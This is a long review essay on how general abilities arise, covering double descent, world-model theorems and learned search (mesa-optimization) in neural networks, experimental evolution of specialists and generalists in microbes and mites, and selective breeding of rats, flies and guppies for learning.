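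Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that the error can then fall again. They trained models to recognise handwritten digits from 10,000 examples, varying the number of features each model could use. As the number of features grew, error on new digits fell, then climbed to a peak at 10,000 features. This was the *interpolation threshold*, where the model first had enough features to fit every example exactly, and there it was useless for classifying new digits. With still more features the error dropped again, ending lower than in the best of the small models. Researchers call this pattern *double descent*. A small neural network trained on 4,000 digits had its peak at about 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of an example and one of the ten possible answers.

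At the threshold, essentially one setting of the parameters fits all the examples, and the resulting function has to bend sharply to reach them. Past the threshold, infinitely many settings fit, so fit alone doesn't determine which one training produces. In the digit experiment, the training method produced the setting with the smallest coefficients, which tends to give the smoothest function. When Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve through ten points, the coefficients had a scaled size of about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the larger model's curve was simpler.

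Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes this as a soft preference for simplicity. His example is a polynomial with 150 powers of *x* and a penalty that grows with each power. It can fit pure noise if it has to, but if the points lie on a straight line it draws a straight line. A standard result in learning theory shows why such a preference helps. For a model that compresses to *K* bits and has learned from *n* examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

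true error ≤ training error + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 60,000 training examples. If it can be compressed to 8,000 bits, its error rate on new examples is below about 22%, with 95% confidence. If it can be compressed to 800 bits, the limit is about 7%. The number of parameters isn't used to calculate these limits, and Wilson reports that large networks often compress to a smaller size after training than small ones do. The guarantee covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples, so it doesn't extend to a different task.

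One possible reason training arrives at simple solutions, even when nobody asks for them, is that more parameter settings produce a given simple behaviour than a given complicated one. If so, almost any method that fits the examples is likely to find a simple solution. Researchers test this idea with "guess and check", drawing parameters at random until a network fits the examples.

Studies disagree about whether guess and check generalises as well as gradient descent. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), one group found that it did about as well, but another found confounding factors in that comparison and got worse results from guessing. The paper then analyses a simplified kind of network mathematically. Guessing got worse as the network got wider, until it was no better than ignoring the training data, but improved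 as the network got deeper, until it was perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for a standard type of network with bounded parameters. Suppose a small network, *w* units wide and *d* layers deep, could explain the data. Then a random choice among all the larger networks that fit, of width *W* and depth *D*, has an error on new examples of at most roughly

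*wdWD* / *n*

leaving out constants and logarithms. A small network can be embedded in a large one in a vast number of ways, and these copies far outnumber the large networks that fit the examples and generalise badly. So at least part of the preference for simplicity can come from the architecture, with no help from gradient descent.

However, double descent is a poor guide to current language models. Belkin and colleagues pointed out that networks trained on very large data sets may have too few parameters to reach the threshold, and Wilson notes that this is often true of language models. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) adds that developers rarely train the models they release at the ratio of text to parameters that makes the best use of training compute. They train smaller models on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

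*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) offers an account that suits language models better. If developers increase text and parameters in proportion, the number of parameters per token (a word or piece of a word) stays constant. Larger models also compress better, and their errors vary less from token to token, so the gap between their performance on training text and on new text should shrink. Neither account implies that size always helps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating double descent as evidence that it does, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that a complete theory exists only for simple cases such as linear regression.

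### Frank's extension to evolution

Frank (2026) applies the theory to living things in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, published in the journal *Evolution* in June. He had already used the Price equation to connect selection with gradient steps. In this paper he asks when selection produces solutions that work beyond the conditions that shaped them. For example, an animal's nervous system might recognise only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, or it might recognise snakes in general.

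His answer depends on treating an organism as a circuit that takes in signals and produces responses. The parts correspond as follows:

| Machine learning | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Regulatory connections, with their strengths and thresholds |
| Training data | The lineage's history of selection |
| Learning algorithm | Natural selection |
| Test data | New environments |

Genes and their products switch other genes on and off through regulatory connections. Frank reasons that if extra parameters help networks generalise, extra regulatory connections should help organisms do the same. He predicts that yeast generalise more than bacteria, and multicellular organisms more than single cells. Statisticians usually penalise complexity, which flattens the peak in error at the threshold, but he thinks complexity is penalised only weakly in biology, so organisms should show the full curve.

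In one version of double descent, which occurs during training, a large network may improve, pass through a brittle phase of memorising, and then improve again. From this he also predicts that recently evolved circuits should be more brittle than old ones.

The paper reports no new data, and its argument holds only if natural selection shares the biases of gradient methods. Some evidence suggests it might. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* explains that many genotypes can produce the same physical form, and that simple forms tend to have the most genotypes. Random mutation therefore produces simple forms more often, even before selection acts. Researchers have found this bias in RNA folding and in models of protein complexes and of the gene network that controls cell division in yeast. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic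 nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue that the bias applies to evolution more broadly. The results on guess and check also support Frank's argument, since random mutation computes no gradient, but the finding about wide networks counts against it.

Even so, a simple form isn't the same as a flexible response. A symmetrical protein may do exactly one job.

A bigger problem is that more parameters help only past the threshold, and Frank doesn't estimate where any organism lies on the curve. Bacteria have relatively few regulatory connections, but their populations are enormous and their generations short, so their history may contain far more data than they have parameters. Models with more data than parameters can generalise well, and adding connections could move a lineage closer to the peak of the curve and make it generalise worse.

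Organisms also have to maintain their parameters. Their unused genes decay, as in the bacteria that never met a certain sugar, whereas a network's spare connections stay as training left them. A new environment can also differ from past ones in ways that new handwritten digits don't differ from the digits a network was trained on. Frank allows that if past environments varied mostly in one direction, selection will have tuned the response well in that direction and poorly in others. He expects extra connections to spread the resulting errors out, so that no single one is severe. Comparing bacteria, yeast and more complex organisms in new conditions could test his predictions, but only if the conditions were equally new to each.

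### What a general agent must contain

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a *world model*, a set of estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state.

The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states, the agent can observe all of them, and the rules never change. The agent always has at least two possible actions and can get from any state to any other. Goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, then anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can work out an estimate whose error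 is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof shows how to estimate a probability from an agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on some unknown share of pushes. An experimenter tells it either to go left and then have the door open at most 3 times in 10 pushes, or to go right and then have it open more than 3 times. A competent robot picks the alternative that is more likely to succeed. The experimenter repeats the test with cut-offs of 4, 5 and so on. If the robot switches from right to left at 7, the door probably opens on about 70% of pushes.

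For a door that opens half the time and a robot with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when goals can have 101 subgoals, and 0.0075 when they can have 10,001. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. For an event that happens once in 1,000 tries, the limit at 101 subgoals is nearly five times the true probability, so a capable agent can be quite wrong about rare events. An agent that cares only about the next state needs no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it chooses perfectly.

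They also tested a simplified method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly observe, and shows that somewhat less general agents must also contain a model.

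Richens and colleagues suggest that broad ability could emerge because a network that has to do well on a variety of training tasks must learn a world model, which could then support tasks it was never trained on. They also suggest that if the risk of death meant that an animal had to succeed without practice, it too would need a world model, and social life or unreliable food might not be needed to explain its intelligence. This resembles Karpathy's argument, but death fits the theorem awkwardly because no action leads from death back to any other state.

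But the theorem assumes an agent that is already general, so it doesn't show that training or selection will produce one. Training could produce separate skills that do well on the training tasks but fail on the wider set of goals, and then the theorem wouldn't apply. Experiments are a better way to find out whether narrow skills need broad training. Richens and colleagues also leave open whether the agent uses its model to plan, because they prove only that its behaviour carries the information.

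### Networks that search for plans

Learning to plan would directly help a system trained on some tasks to do others, because it could search for a good plan without having met the problem before. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce such a system. They call a network a *mesa-optimizer* if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some objective. They illustrated the idea with evolution, though only as an analogy. Plants mostly carry out responses that selection has already tuned, while humans can work out new ones, such as building computers.

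Their conditions, which they also published separately as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, begin with variety. Training can put its effort into tuning responses in advance, or into building a network that works out its own responses. Suppose training has a total effort of *P* to spend on *N* situations that each need a different response. If it spends *f* of this on building a search ability that contributes *x* in every situation, the effort that reaches each situation is

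(*P* − *f*)/*N* + *x*

With *P* = 1,000, *f* = 600 and *x* = 20, tuning alone gives 100 per situation and search gives 60 when there are 10 situations. With 1,000 situations, tuning alone gives 1 and search gives 20.4. The trade-off is much like the one between inborn behaviour and learning in animals.

Hubinger and colleagues also expected networks to learn search when training favours compact solutions, because a method for solving any maze takes less space to write down than directions for one long maze. The network must be able to represent a search algorithm, and training must be able to reach it through small steps that nearly all improve performance. Memory for intermediate results should help, and so should tasks that involve predicting people, since people search for plans themselves. Penalties on running time should make learned search less likely. In 2019 they thought it would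 appear mainly in systems more advanced than those available then, and they called the conditions for it very poorly understood.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a post from 2022, disputes the point about compactness. A short program can take a very long time to run, and a search often does. A standard network does a fixed amount of computation in each pass through its layers, so any computation it uses to compare alternatives isn't available for better rules of thumb. The genomic bottleneck favours compact methods in evolution, but gradient descent has no equivalent. The post accepts that gradient descent might still favour search in tasks with few shortcuts, such as random mazes.

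*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy* also objects that search requires repeating the same steps many times, which evolution can set up more easily than gradient descent. A gene or neuron can act repeatedly during a life, so one mutation can set up a repeating process. In a standard language model, each parameter acts at only one stage of a pass, so the network would need a separate copy of the procedure for every repetition. The author believes that gradient descent would rarely assemble so many interdependent parts.

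In reply to the 2022 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that search needn't mean trying thousands of options. He said people facing a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, which work across many kinds of problem and save computation. The dispute is partly about definitions, because the post counts a process as search only if it evaluates many candidates. Wentworth's wider meaning matters more for breadth of ability, since a general way of solving problems would produce a generalist whether or not it listed every option.

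The objection about loops has also weakened. Small, simplified transformers (the type of network behind most language models) can learn a variant of gradient descent within their layers, at least on particular problems. Gradient descent also changes many parameters at once, as *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent* later conceded, so it may be able to build an algorithm whose parts are useless separately. A language model doesn't have to finish its work in one pass either. OpenAI's o1 and similar models learn by reinforcement to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The same parameters act again for every word, and the text serves as a memory for intermediate results, one of the conditions Hubinger and colleagues listed.

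## Specialists and generalists evolved in the laboratory

Many bacteria and yeasts go through several generations a day, so biologists can watch selection produce specialists or generalists instead of inferring it from living species. In *experimental evolution*, researchers divide one ancestral stock into several matching populations, or replicates, and keep them for many generations in an environment that stays constant or changes on a schedule. They compare the descendants with the ancestor in the environment where the descendants evolved and in others. A change that appears in every replicate probably comes from selection, because changes due to chance would usually differ between replicates.

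Wild organisms first have to adapt to the laboratory itself, which can hide a trade-off, as Fox and Lenski (2015) point out in *From Here to Eternity*. Wild bacteria that evolve at 42°C and also get better at living in flasks may outgrow their ancestor at 32°C, even if adapting to heat has made them worse at coping with cold. Richard Lenski and Albert Bennett therefore started a temperature experiment with bacteria that had already adapted to the laboratory.

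### The long-term *E. coli* experiment

Those bacteria came from an experiment that Lenski began in February 1988 with 12 populations of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium. Glucose was the only food in the flasks that the bacteria could use. Every day, apart from a few interruptions, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where it multiplies a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations until the glucose runs out. The bacteria reproduce asexually, so all the variation available to selection comes from new mutations (*What is adaptation by natural selection?*). Researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reported that the frozen samples had reached generation 82,500.

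By generation 20,000, fitness on glucose had risen by about 70%. *The stagnation paradox* points out that this fitness was measured in competition with the ancestor in a shared flask. When grown alone, the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor.

*The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) describes how the abilities of bacteria changed over decades of living on glucose. During the first 2,000 generations, these abilities mostly broadened. In one well-studied clone, respiration had improved in 171 cases and worsened in only 32. By generation 20,000, however, all the populations grew more poorly than the ancestor above 40°C and below 20°C, and respiration tests showed widespread losses on unused foods.

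In 2000, Cooper and Lenski attributed the losses on unused foods mainly to trade-offs. The losses had come early, when the bacteria were adapting to glucose fastest, and many populations had lost the same abilities. Decay through disuse seemed too slow to explain this. With about one mutation per thousand cell divisions, only about 20 neutral mutations should have spread through a population in 20,000 generations. Some populations had become *mutators*, with faulty DNA repair that raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold. Decay should have affected these populations most, but they had lost only slightly more than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

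Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, found that the respiration test was misleading. It showed the evolved bacteria getting worse on glucose, the one food on which they had certainly improved. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, it also detected respiration although the bacteria did not grow. Leiby and Marx measured growth rates directly, in shaken plates that were more like the original flasks. At generation 20,000, they found 165 improvements over the ancestor and 99 declines. At generation 50,000, they found 119 improvements and 167 declines, and most of the declines were in mutators.

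| | Slower than the ancestor at generation 20,000 | Slower than the ancestor at generation 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutators | 41 of 88 measurements (47%) | 115 of 154 (75%) |
| Other bacteria | 58 of 176 (33%) | 52 of 132 (39%) |

The totals differ because more populations had become mutators by the later date. Adapting to glucose should have exposed mutators and non-mutators to much the same trade-offs, so the large gap between them suggests that accumulated mutations were responsible. A test at a lower temperature supported this explanation. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, and cooler conditions can partly compensate. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, mutators regained the ability to grow in 35 of the 61 cases where they had lost it, compared with 6 of 23 for non-mutators.

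Some trade-offs remain likely. All the populations lost the ability to use ribose early on, and growth on maltose tended to decline. Populations can also adapt to glucose through different mutations with different side effects, so trade-offs need not cause the same losses in every population. Leiby and Marx acknowledge that only inserting mutations one at a time would establish the cause of each loss. Even so, after 50,000 generations on one sugar, bacteria with normal mutation rates grew faster than the ancestor on the tested foods more often than they grew slower. These gains are more striking because Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the respiration test had shown consistent losses.

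Other unused abilities also declined. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports tests with 15 antibiotics that the populations had not encountered during the experiment. Clear losses of resistance were ten times as common as clear gains.

Some of the improvements on other foods may be transfer. For example, mutations that improved glucose uptake also improved growth on other sugars that enter the cell the same way. But the bacteria did encounter some of the other foods, because they excrete acetate as they grow and dying cells release their contents. By generation 20,000, the most consistent improvement was on acetate. How closely the use of a food resembled the use of glucose did not predict whether growth on it would improve.

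These by-products also allowed more than one kind of specialist to live in the same flask. According to *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community*, 9 of the 12 populations split into two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. In the best-studied case, one lineage grows faster on glucose, while the other uses acetate and survives better after the glucose runs out. Rueffler and colleagues' models allow for this kind of split, in which each type does best when it is rare.

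### Experiments in changing environments

In *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach adaptive outcomes*, Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested whether a changing environment produces generalists. They evolved 448 lineages of brewer's yeast for 50 days, or about 500 generations, some with salt and others with copper. The dose either stayed at 0%, 40% or 80% of the amount that would kill the ancestor, or alternated daily (about every ten generations) between two levels, such as 0% and 80%.

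Fasanello and colleagues then plotted each lineage's fitness without the chemical against its fitness at the 80% dose. They drew a straight line from the average of the lineages that evolved at a constant 0% to the average of those that evolved at a constant 80%. As in Levins's model, a lineage below the line has given up performance for breadth.

| Lineages from alternating doses | Below the line | No clear difference | Above the line |
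|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 58 (55%) | 30 (29%) | 17 (16%) |
| Copper | 46 (52%) | 34 (39%) | 8 (9%) |

The paper gives the share below the line for copper as 82%, but its counts give 52%. Breadth therefore reduced performance in about half the lineages, but a minority had a combination of abilities that put them above the line. The line joins two averages, so some lineages from constant environments presumably lie above it too. Fasanello and colleagues suggest that alternating conditions helped the yeast reach solutions that were hard to find under constant selection.

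A direct trade-off does not explain all of the generalists' disadvantages. Yeast that adapted to a constant high dose of salt got worse at living without it, and yeast that adapted to life without salt got worse at the high dose. Copper did not produce this pattern, and yeast that evolved without it often improved at the high dose. Yet most of the lineages that alternated between copper levels fell below the line. They may have adapted more slowly, as Bono and colleagues' theory of generalists would predict, in which case the disadvantage might shrink with time.

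In a study of crop pests, the disadvantage of being a generalist grew instead. Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, took wheat curl mites from wheat and kept ten lines on wheat, ten on barley, and ten that switched between the two every three generations. After 45 generations, the alternating lines did as well on wheat as the ancestor and much better on barley, where their populations grew to nearly three times the size of the ancestor's in a two-week test.

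The table compares the alternating lines with the two kinds of specialist. A value of 2 means that a population from the alternating lines was twice as large after two weeks as one from the specialist lines that started with the same number of females. The brome test took place at generation 45 and the others at generation 60.

| Test plant | Alternating lines relative to wheat lines | Alternating lines relative to barley lines |
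|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 0.6 | 0.9 (no clear difference) |
| Barley | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Rye | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Brome | 24 | 2.4 |

The generalists did worse than each specialist on that specialist's own plant. On barley, they had no disadvantage at generation 45 but had one by generation 60, as the barley specialists kept improving. But the generalists did better on rye and brome, which none of the lines had lived on during the experiment. This is the clearest sign of transfer in these experiments, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap on brome came from the generalists improving rather than the wheat specialists getting worse.

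It is also unclear why the mites could live on a broader range of plants. Each mite may have become better at coping with plant defences in general. Alternatively, the population may have kept a mixture of mites suited to different plants, and some of these mites happened to do well on the new plants. The population would then be a generalist even though individual mites might not be.

Alternating environments can also produce generalists that do as well as specialists. Dutilleul, Réale and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments*, raised roundworms for 22 generations with uranium, with salt, or with the two in alternate generations. The worms from the alternating environment did at least as well with each pollutant as worms that had evolved with that pollutant alone. In a clean environment, all the worms that had adapted to pollution did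 worse than the control worms, but those adapted to both pollutants did no worse than those adapted to one. Worms that had evolved with uranium were also as fit in salt as worms that had evolved with salt, so adapting to uranium gave some protection against salt. In Levins's model, selection favours generalists when trade-offs are this weak.

The pattern of change may also matter. Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, moved 24 populations of *E. coli* between 15°C and 43°C, near the limits of what the bacteria can survive. In 16 populations, the temperature changed whenever the bacteria reached a certain density, so they had to grow at both temperatures. In the other eight, it changed at random times. Lambros and colleagues called a strain a generalist if it grew faster than its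 starting strain at both temperatures.

Generalists were more common under regular change than under random change, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). The paper's summary also describes random change as favouring specialists, but the number of specialists did not differ clearly between the two kinds of environment (*p* = 0.67). No populations evolved at a constant 15°C or 43°C, so the experiment can't show whether a generalist was worse than a specialist would have been.

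Two strains from the slower of the regular schedules grew at 15°C at least as well as their starting strain if they had just been at 43°C, but worse if they had been at 15°C beforehand. Good performance at both temperatures therefore depended partly on the schedule the bacteria had evolved with, and a test at a steady 15°C would have underestimated that performance.

### A survey of yeast species

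Experiments cover a tiny part of evolutionary history. Opulente, LaBella and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts*, assembled the genomes of 1,154 yeast strains from 1,051 species, nearly all the known species in a group that has been diversifying for more than 400 million years. They grew 853 of the strains on 18 carbon sources, mostly sugars. They classified 95 strains as generalists, which could use significantly more of the sources than chance would predict, and 110 as specialists, which could use significantly fewer. The typical generalist could use 12 sources and the typical specialist four.

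Specialists usually grew more slowly than generalists on the foods they could use, the opposite of what a general trade-off between breadth and growth rate would produce. Of the specialists' growth rates, 15% were in the fastest quarter for that food, compared with 33% of the generalists'. A specialist might still excel on its favourite food, so Opulente and colleagues also compared each strain's single best growth rate. The gap was wider by this measure, with 9% of specialists and 43% of generalists in the fastest quarter. No specialist was the fastest yeast on any of the 18 foods.

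Strains that could use many carbon sources also tended to use many nitrogen sources, and only one carbon generalist was a nitrogen specialist. Strains had about 36 more genes, on average, for each additional carbon source they could use. This is compatible with Frank's prediction that more complex organisms generalise better, but it is a weak test because many of those genes may only help with using particular foods.

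The family tree suggests that specialists arose as yeasts repeatedly lost genes and abilities, while generalists kept old abilities or gained new ones. The team could not properly test whether habitat explained the difference, because it had only one recorded habitat for each strain. But generalists and specialists often came from similar places, including a pair that lived in the tunnels of the same species of wood-boring beetle.

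Chris Todd Hittinger, one of the study's leaders, says in the Great Lakes Bioenergy Research Center's *These Jacks-of-all-trades are masters, too* that the lack of trade-offs "really, really surprised" the team. Without trade-offs, it is unclear why any yeasts are specialists. Generalists may keep turning into specialists when they lose genes they don't currently need. Leiby and Marx observed the same kind of decay in *E. coli*. It was slow in populations with normal mutation rates, but yeasts have had vastly more time.

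### Why the survey and the experiments differ

An experiment and a survey can both be right, because they compare different things. Experiments compare close relatives that differ mainly in where they evolved. The survey compares species that may also differ in how well their cells work overall, which can hide a trade-off. A yeast with an efficient metabolism might grow quickly on many sugars, even if each further improvement on one sugar would make it worse on another. Similarly, a household that spends more on its house has less left for a car, but households with expensive houses still tend to have expensive cars, because some households are richer.

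Time also matters, though more generations could make trade-offs either less common or more common. In 500 generations, only a few of Fasanello and colleagues' yeasts evolved to do well in both environments. Over millions of years, good generalists would have many more chances to arise and spread, while poor ones would tend to die out or lose some of their abilities. A survey of living species would then mostly find good generalists. On the other hand, a short experiment can end before a population gets close to the Pareto front, where trade-offs appear. An experiment that stopped at generation 45 would have missed the mites' poorer performance on barley.

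The survey also measured growth in the laboratory, so it may have missed a specialist's advantages. A specialist might survive starvation better, tolerate a poison in its host plant, or thrive on a food that was not among the 18. Hittinger acknowledges that laboratory tests can't reproduce the soil, bark and insect guts where yeasts live. The *E. coli* experiment is a reason to take this limitation seriously, because switching from measuring respiration to measuring growth reversed the main conclusion about the same bacteria.

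The survey is therefore good evidence that generalists need not grow slowly, but weaker evidence that breadth involves no trade-offs. It also can't show what would happen if selection made one of these yeasts better at using a particular sugar.

### From sugars to cognition

These studies are only indirect evidence about cognition. A yeast often needs particular enzymes to use a particular sugar, so it can come to use more sugars by gaining enzymes that do little for its other abilities. An animal may use the same memory and attention to find food, avoid predators and keep track of rivals. Improving them could help with all three, so transfer between abilities would be more common than it is between sugars. But brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which leaves an animal that grows more of it with less for everything else, while a yeast may need very little energy to carry a few spare enzyme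 genes.

Disuse may also work differently in animals. An animal that stops hunting one kind of prey may still use the same learning ability to find other food, so selection would continue to maintain that ability. Selection would protect a mechanism used only for hunting that prey no more than it protects a bacterium's genes for an unused sugar. How quickly an animal's unused abilities decay should therefore depend on how much machinery they share with abilities it still uses, which cannot be determined by measuring bacterial growth on sugars.

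## Breeding animals for learning ability and brain size

Breeders can select directly for learning ability by testing every animal and mating the ones that do best. If the descendants improve on other tasks as well as the breeder's test, selection has produced a broader ability rather than one specific to that test. Psychologists began such experiments with rats in the 1920s, and biologists have since bred fruit flies for learning and guppies for brain size.

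### Tryon's maze-bright and maze-dull rats

*Tolman and Tryon* (Innis, 1992) credits the psychologist Edward Tolman with the first published study of breeding rats for maze learning. His bright and dull lines differed after one generation, but the gap narrowed in the next. The textbook *Behavior Genetics* (1960) lists an unreliable maze among the weaknesses of his experiment. If a rat's score is mostly luck, mating the best scorers does little to select for learning ability.

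Tolman's student Robert Tryon used a much better test. Hall's *The Genetics of Behavior* (1951) quotes his account. Tryon started in 1927 with 142 rats of mixed ancestry and ran each one 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys. A machine delivered the rats into the maze so nobody handled them, and an electric recorder logged each run. A rat's score was the total number of times it entered a blind alley. Tryon mated the brightest rats from the brightest litters with each other, did the same with the dullest rats from the dullest litters, and repeated this for 18 generations.

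In *Individual Differences*, Tryon (1942) recommended checking the consistency of rats' maze scores by comparing each rat's errors on odd-numbered runs with its errors on even-numbered runs. In a 17-alley maze, consistency reached 0.99, where 1 is perfect. When he retested rats six to eight months later, their old and new scores still correlated at about 0.8.

By about the seventh generation, the bright and dull strains hardly overlapped, and further breeding had little effect. The psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode raised a doubt about experiments of this kind. In 1963 they told students that ordinary rats were either bright or dull, and the rats labeled bright did slightly better. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an online overview, argues that the effect of the students' expectations was far smaller than the gap between Tryon's strains, and that Tryon's machinery prevented anyone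 from influencing a run.

### What the bright rats were better at

Tryon warned that the phrase "maze ability" suggests a capacity to learn all kinds of mazes. He advised psychologists to define what they measured as errors in one particular maze under stated conditions.

In 1949 the psychologist L. V. Searle published results from many other tests of both strains, and *Behavior Genetics* summarises them. The dull rats did as well as or better than the bright ones on three of five maze measures. The strains also differed in temperament. Bright rats were keener on food, less easily distracted and more timid in an open space, and they made less effort to escape from water. Dull rats were about average or better at escaping from water, but they were afraid of the mechanical parts of the apparatus.

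These differences could have affected the original scores. Tryon rewarded his rats with food, so a hungrier rat had more reason to learn the route. Automating the maze removed the influence of human handlers, but it may also have lowered the scores of rats that feared machinery. Hall reports that Tryon himself observed a similar pattern, with bright rats more upset than dull rats outside the maze and less upset inside it.

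Searle also measured 30 variables in ten rats from each strain and correlated each rat's full set of results with every other rat's. The average correlation was 0.59 between bright rats, 0.53 between dull rats, and −0.19 between bright and dull rats. Breeding on a single score had therefore produced two distinct types of rat, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

The strains also approached problems differently. Another psychologist, I. Krechevsky, put rats from both strains in a box where the correct path changed at random, so no rule worked. Hall reports that the bright rats mostly tried spatial rules, such as turning to a particular side, while the dull rats mostly tried visual ones. Unselected rats used both about equally. A preference for spatial rules would help in a maze of T-junctions but could hurt where a light marked the right path.

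Hunger and fear probably don't explain the whole gap between the strains, because Tryon found in unpublished work that drastic changes in motivation didn't remove it. Tryon (1939) had also concluded from earlier experiments that sharper hearing, smell or touch didn't explain maze ability. He thought rats differed in how they grasped the relations between parts of the maze. The bright strain may well have learned better, but mainly in places like the one where Tryon had tested its ancestors.

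W. T. Heron's rats, selected on another automatic maze, showed a somewhat different pattern. Heron (1935) proposed testing whether bright rats would also be better at telling brightnesses apart, opening a problem box or responding after a delay. *The Inheritance of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability* (Heron, 1941) reports that by the 16th generation the dull rats were making about 116 errors to the bright rats' 47. An early test of his strains, summarised in *Behavior Genetics*, found that the bright rats were also better in a different type of maze. They were no more active than the dull rats, showed no stronger drive and were no quicker to escape an electric shock. Selection in one maze can therefore improve performance in another, but a second maze is a modest test of transfer.

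Tryon and Heron each bred only one bright and one dull strain. Without replicate strains, other differences between the two, such as in timidity, could have arisen by chance rather than as a side effect of selecting for maze running.

A third programme, at McGill University, used a different test. W. R. Thompson put rats in an open enclosure with movable barriers, which he rearranged to make 24 problems. The second twelve were mirror images of the first. Each rat first had long practice on simple problems to reduce the effects of fear and unfamiliarity. The strains again separated within a few generations, but this time they were about equally emotional, and the bright rats were only slightly and not significantly keener on food. These results suggest that selection on a broader test is less likely to favour rats that merely suit the apparatus.

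Even so, a bred difference in learning could depend heavily on upbringing. In *Effects of enriched and restricted early environments on the learning ability*, Cooper and Zubek (1958) raised bright and dull rats in different kinds of cage. In ordinary cages, the bright rats learned better. In cages full of objects to explore, the dull rats caught up, while the bright ones did not improve. In bare cages, the bright rats fell to the level of the dull ones. The problems may have been too easy to separate the best rats and too hard to separate the worst, but the bright strain clearly did not have an advantage in every environment.

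### Fruit flies bred for learning

In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) selected flies for learning over 51 generations. The flies could lay eggs on orange-flavoured or pineapple-flavoured food. One flavour was paired with bitter quinine, and selection favoured flies that remembered to avoid that flavour later. Control populations lived under the same conditions without selection for learning. The selected flies became much better learners than the controls, which stayed close to the ancestral level.

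The selected flies also did better than their ancestors on several other learning tasks, though these results were unpublished when Kawecki's team first mentioned them. If the results hold up, selection on one problem improved learning more broadly in flies than in Tryon's rats. The fly task may have been less likely to produce side effects such as a love of food or a fear of machinery, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used very different species and tests.

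Mery and Kawecki (2003) found in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* that larval competitive ability consistently declined in populations selected for better learning. The decline occurred whether or not the larvae used their learning ability. It therefore differs from the practice time that Zador counted against learners, and it suggests that simply building the capacity to learn takes substantial resources.

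Burger and colleagues, who found the trade-off between learning and lifespan, also tested it in the other direction. When young, flies bred to live longer learned almost 40% less well than normal flies, though the gap closed as they aged. Because the trade-off appears whichever trait breeders select, it is less likely to be an accident of one breeding programme.

Kawecki and Mery (2006), in *Genetically idiosyncratic responses of Drosophila melanogaster populations to selection for improved learning*, crossed the selected populations with one another and found that they had improved in genetically different ways. A drawback shared by all of them is therefore more likely to come from better learning than from a side effect of one particular gene.

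### Guppies bred for brain size

A breeder can select for something that many abilities might share, such as brain size, instead of for performance on a test. An early experiment of this kind bred a strain of small-brained rats that learned more slowly than ordinary rats, and the gap grew over three generations. But Heron's bright rats did not have significantly heavier brains than his dull ones, so selection for maze learning can succeed without enlarging the brain.

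The largest body of evidence comes from guppies, small tropical fish that breed quickly. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*, describe the method:

1. Set up three separate populations of 75 pairs each, and let every pair breed.
2. Kill the parents, weigh their brains, and calculate how much heavier or lighter each brain is than expected for a fish of that length.
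3. Add the two parents' figures together and rank the pairs.
4. Breed the next generation of the large-brained line from the offspring of the top 15 pairs, and that of the small-brained line from the offspring of the bottom 15, never mating siblings.

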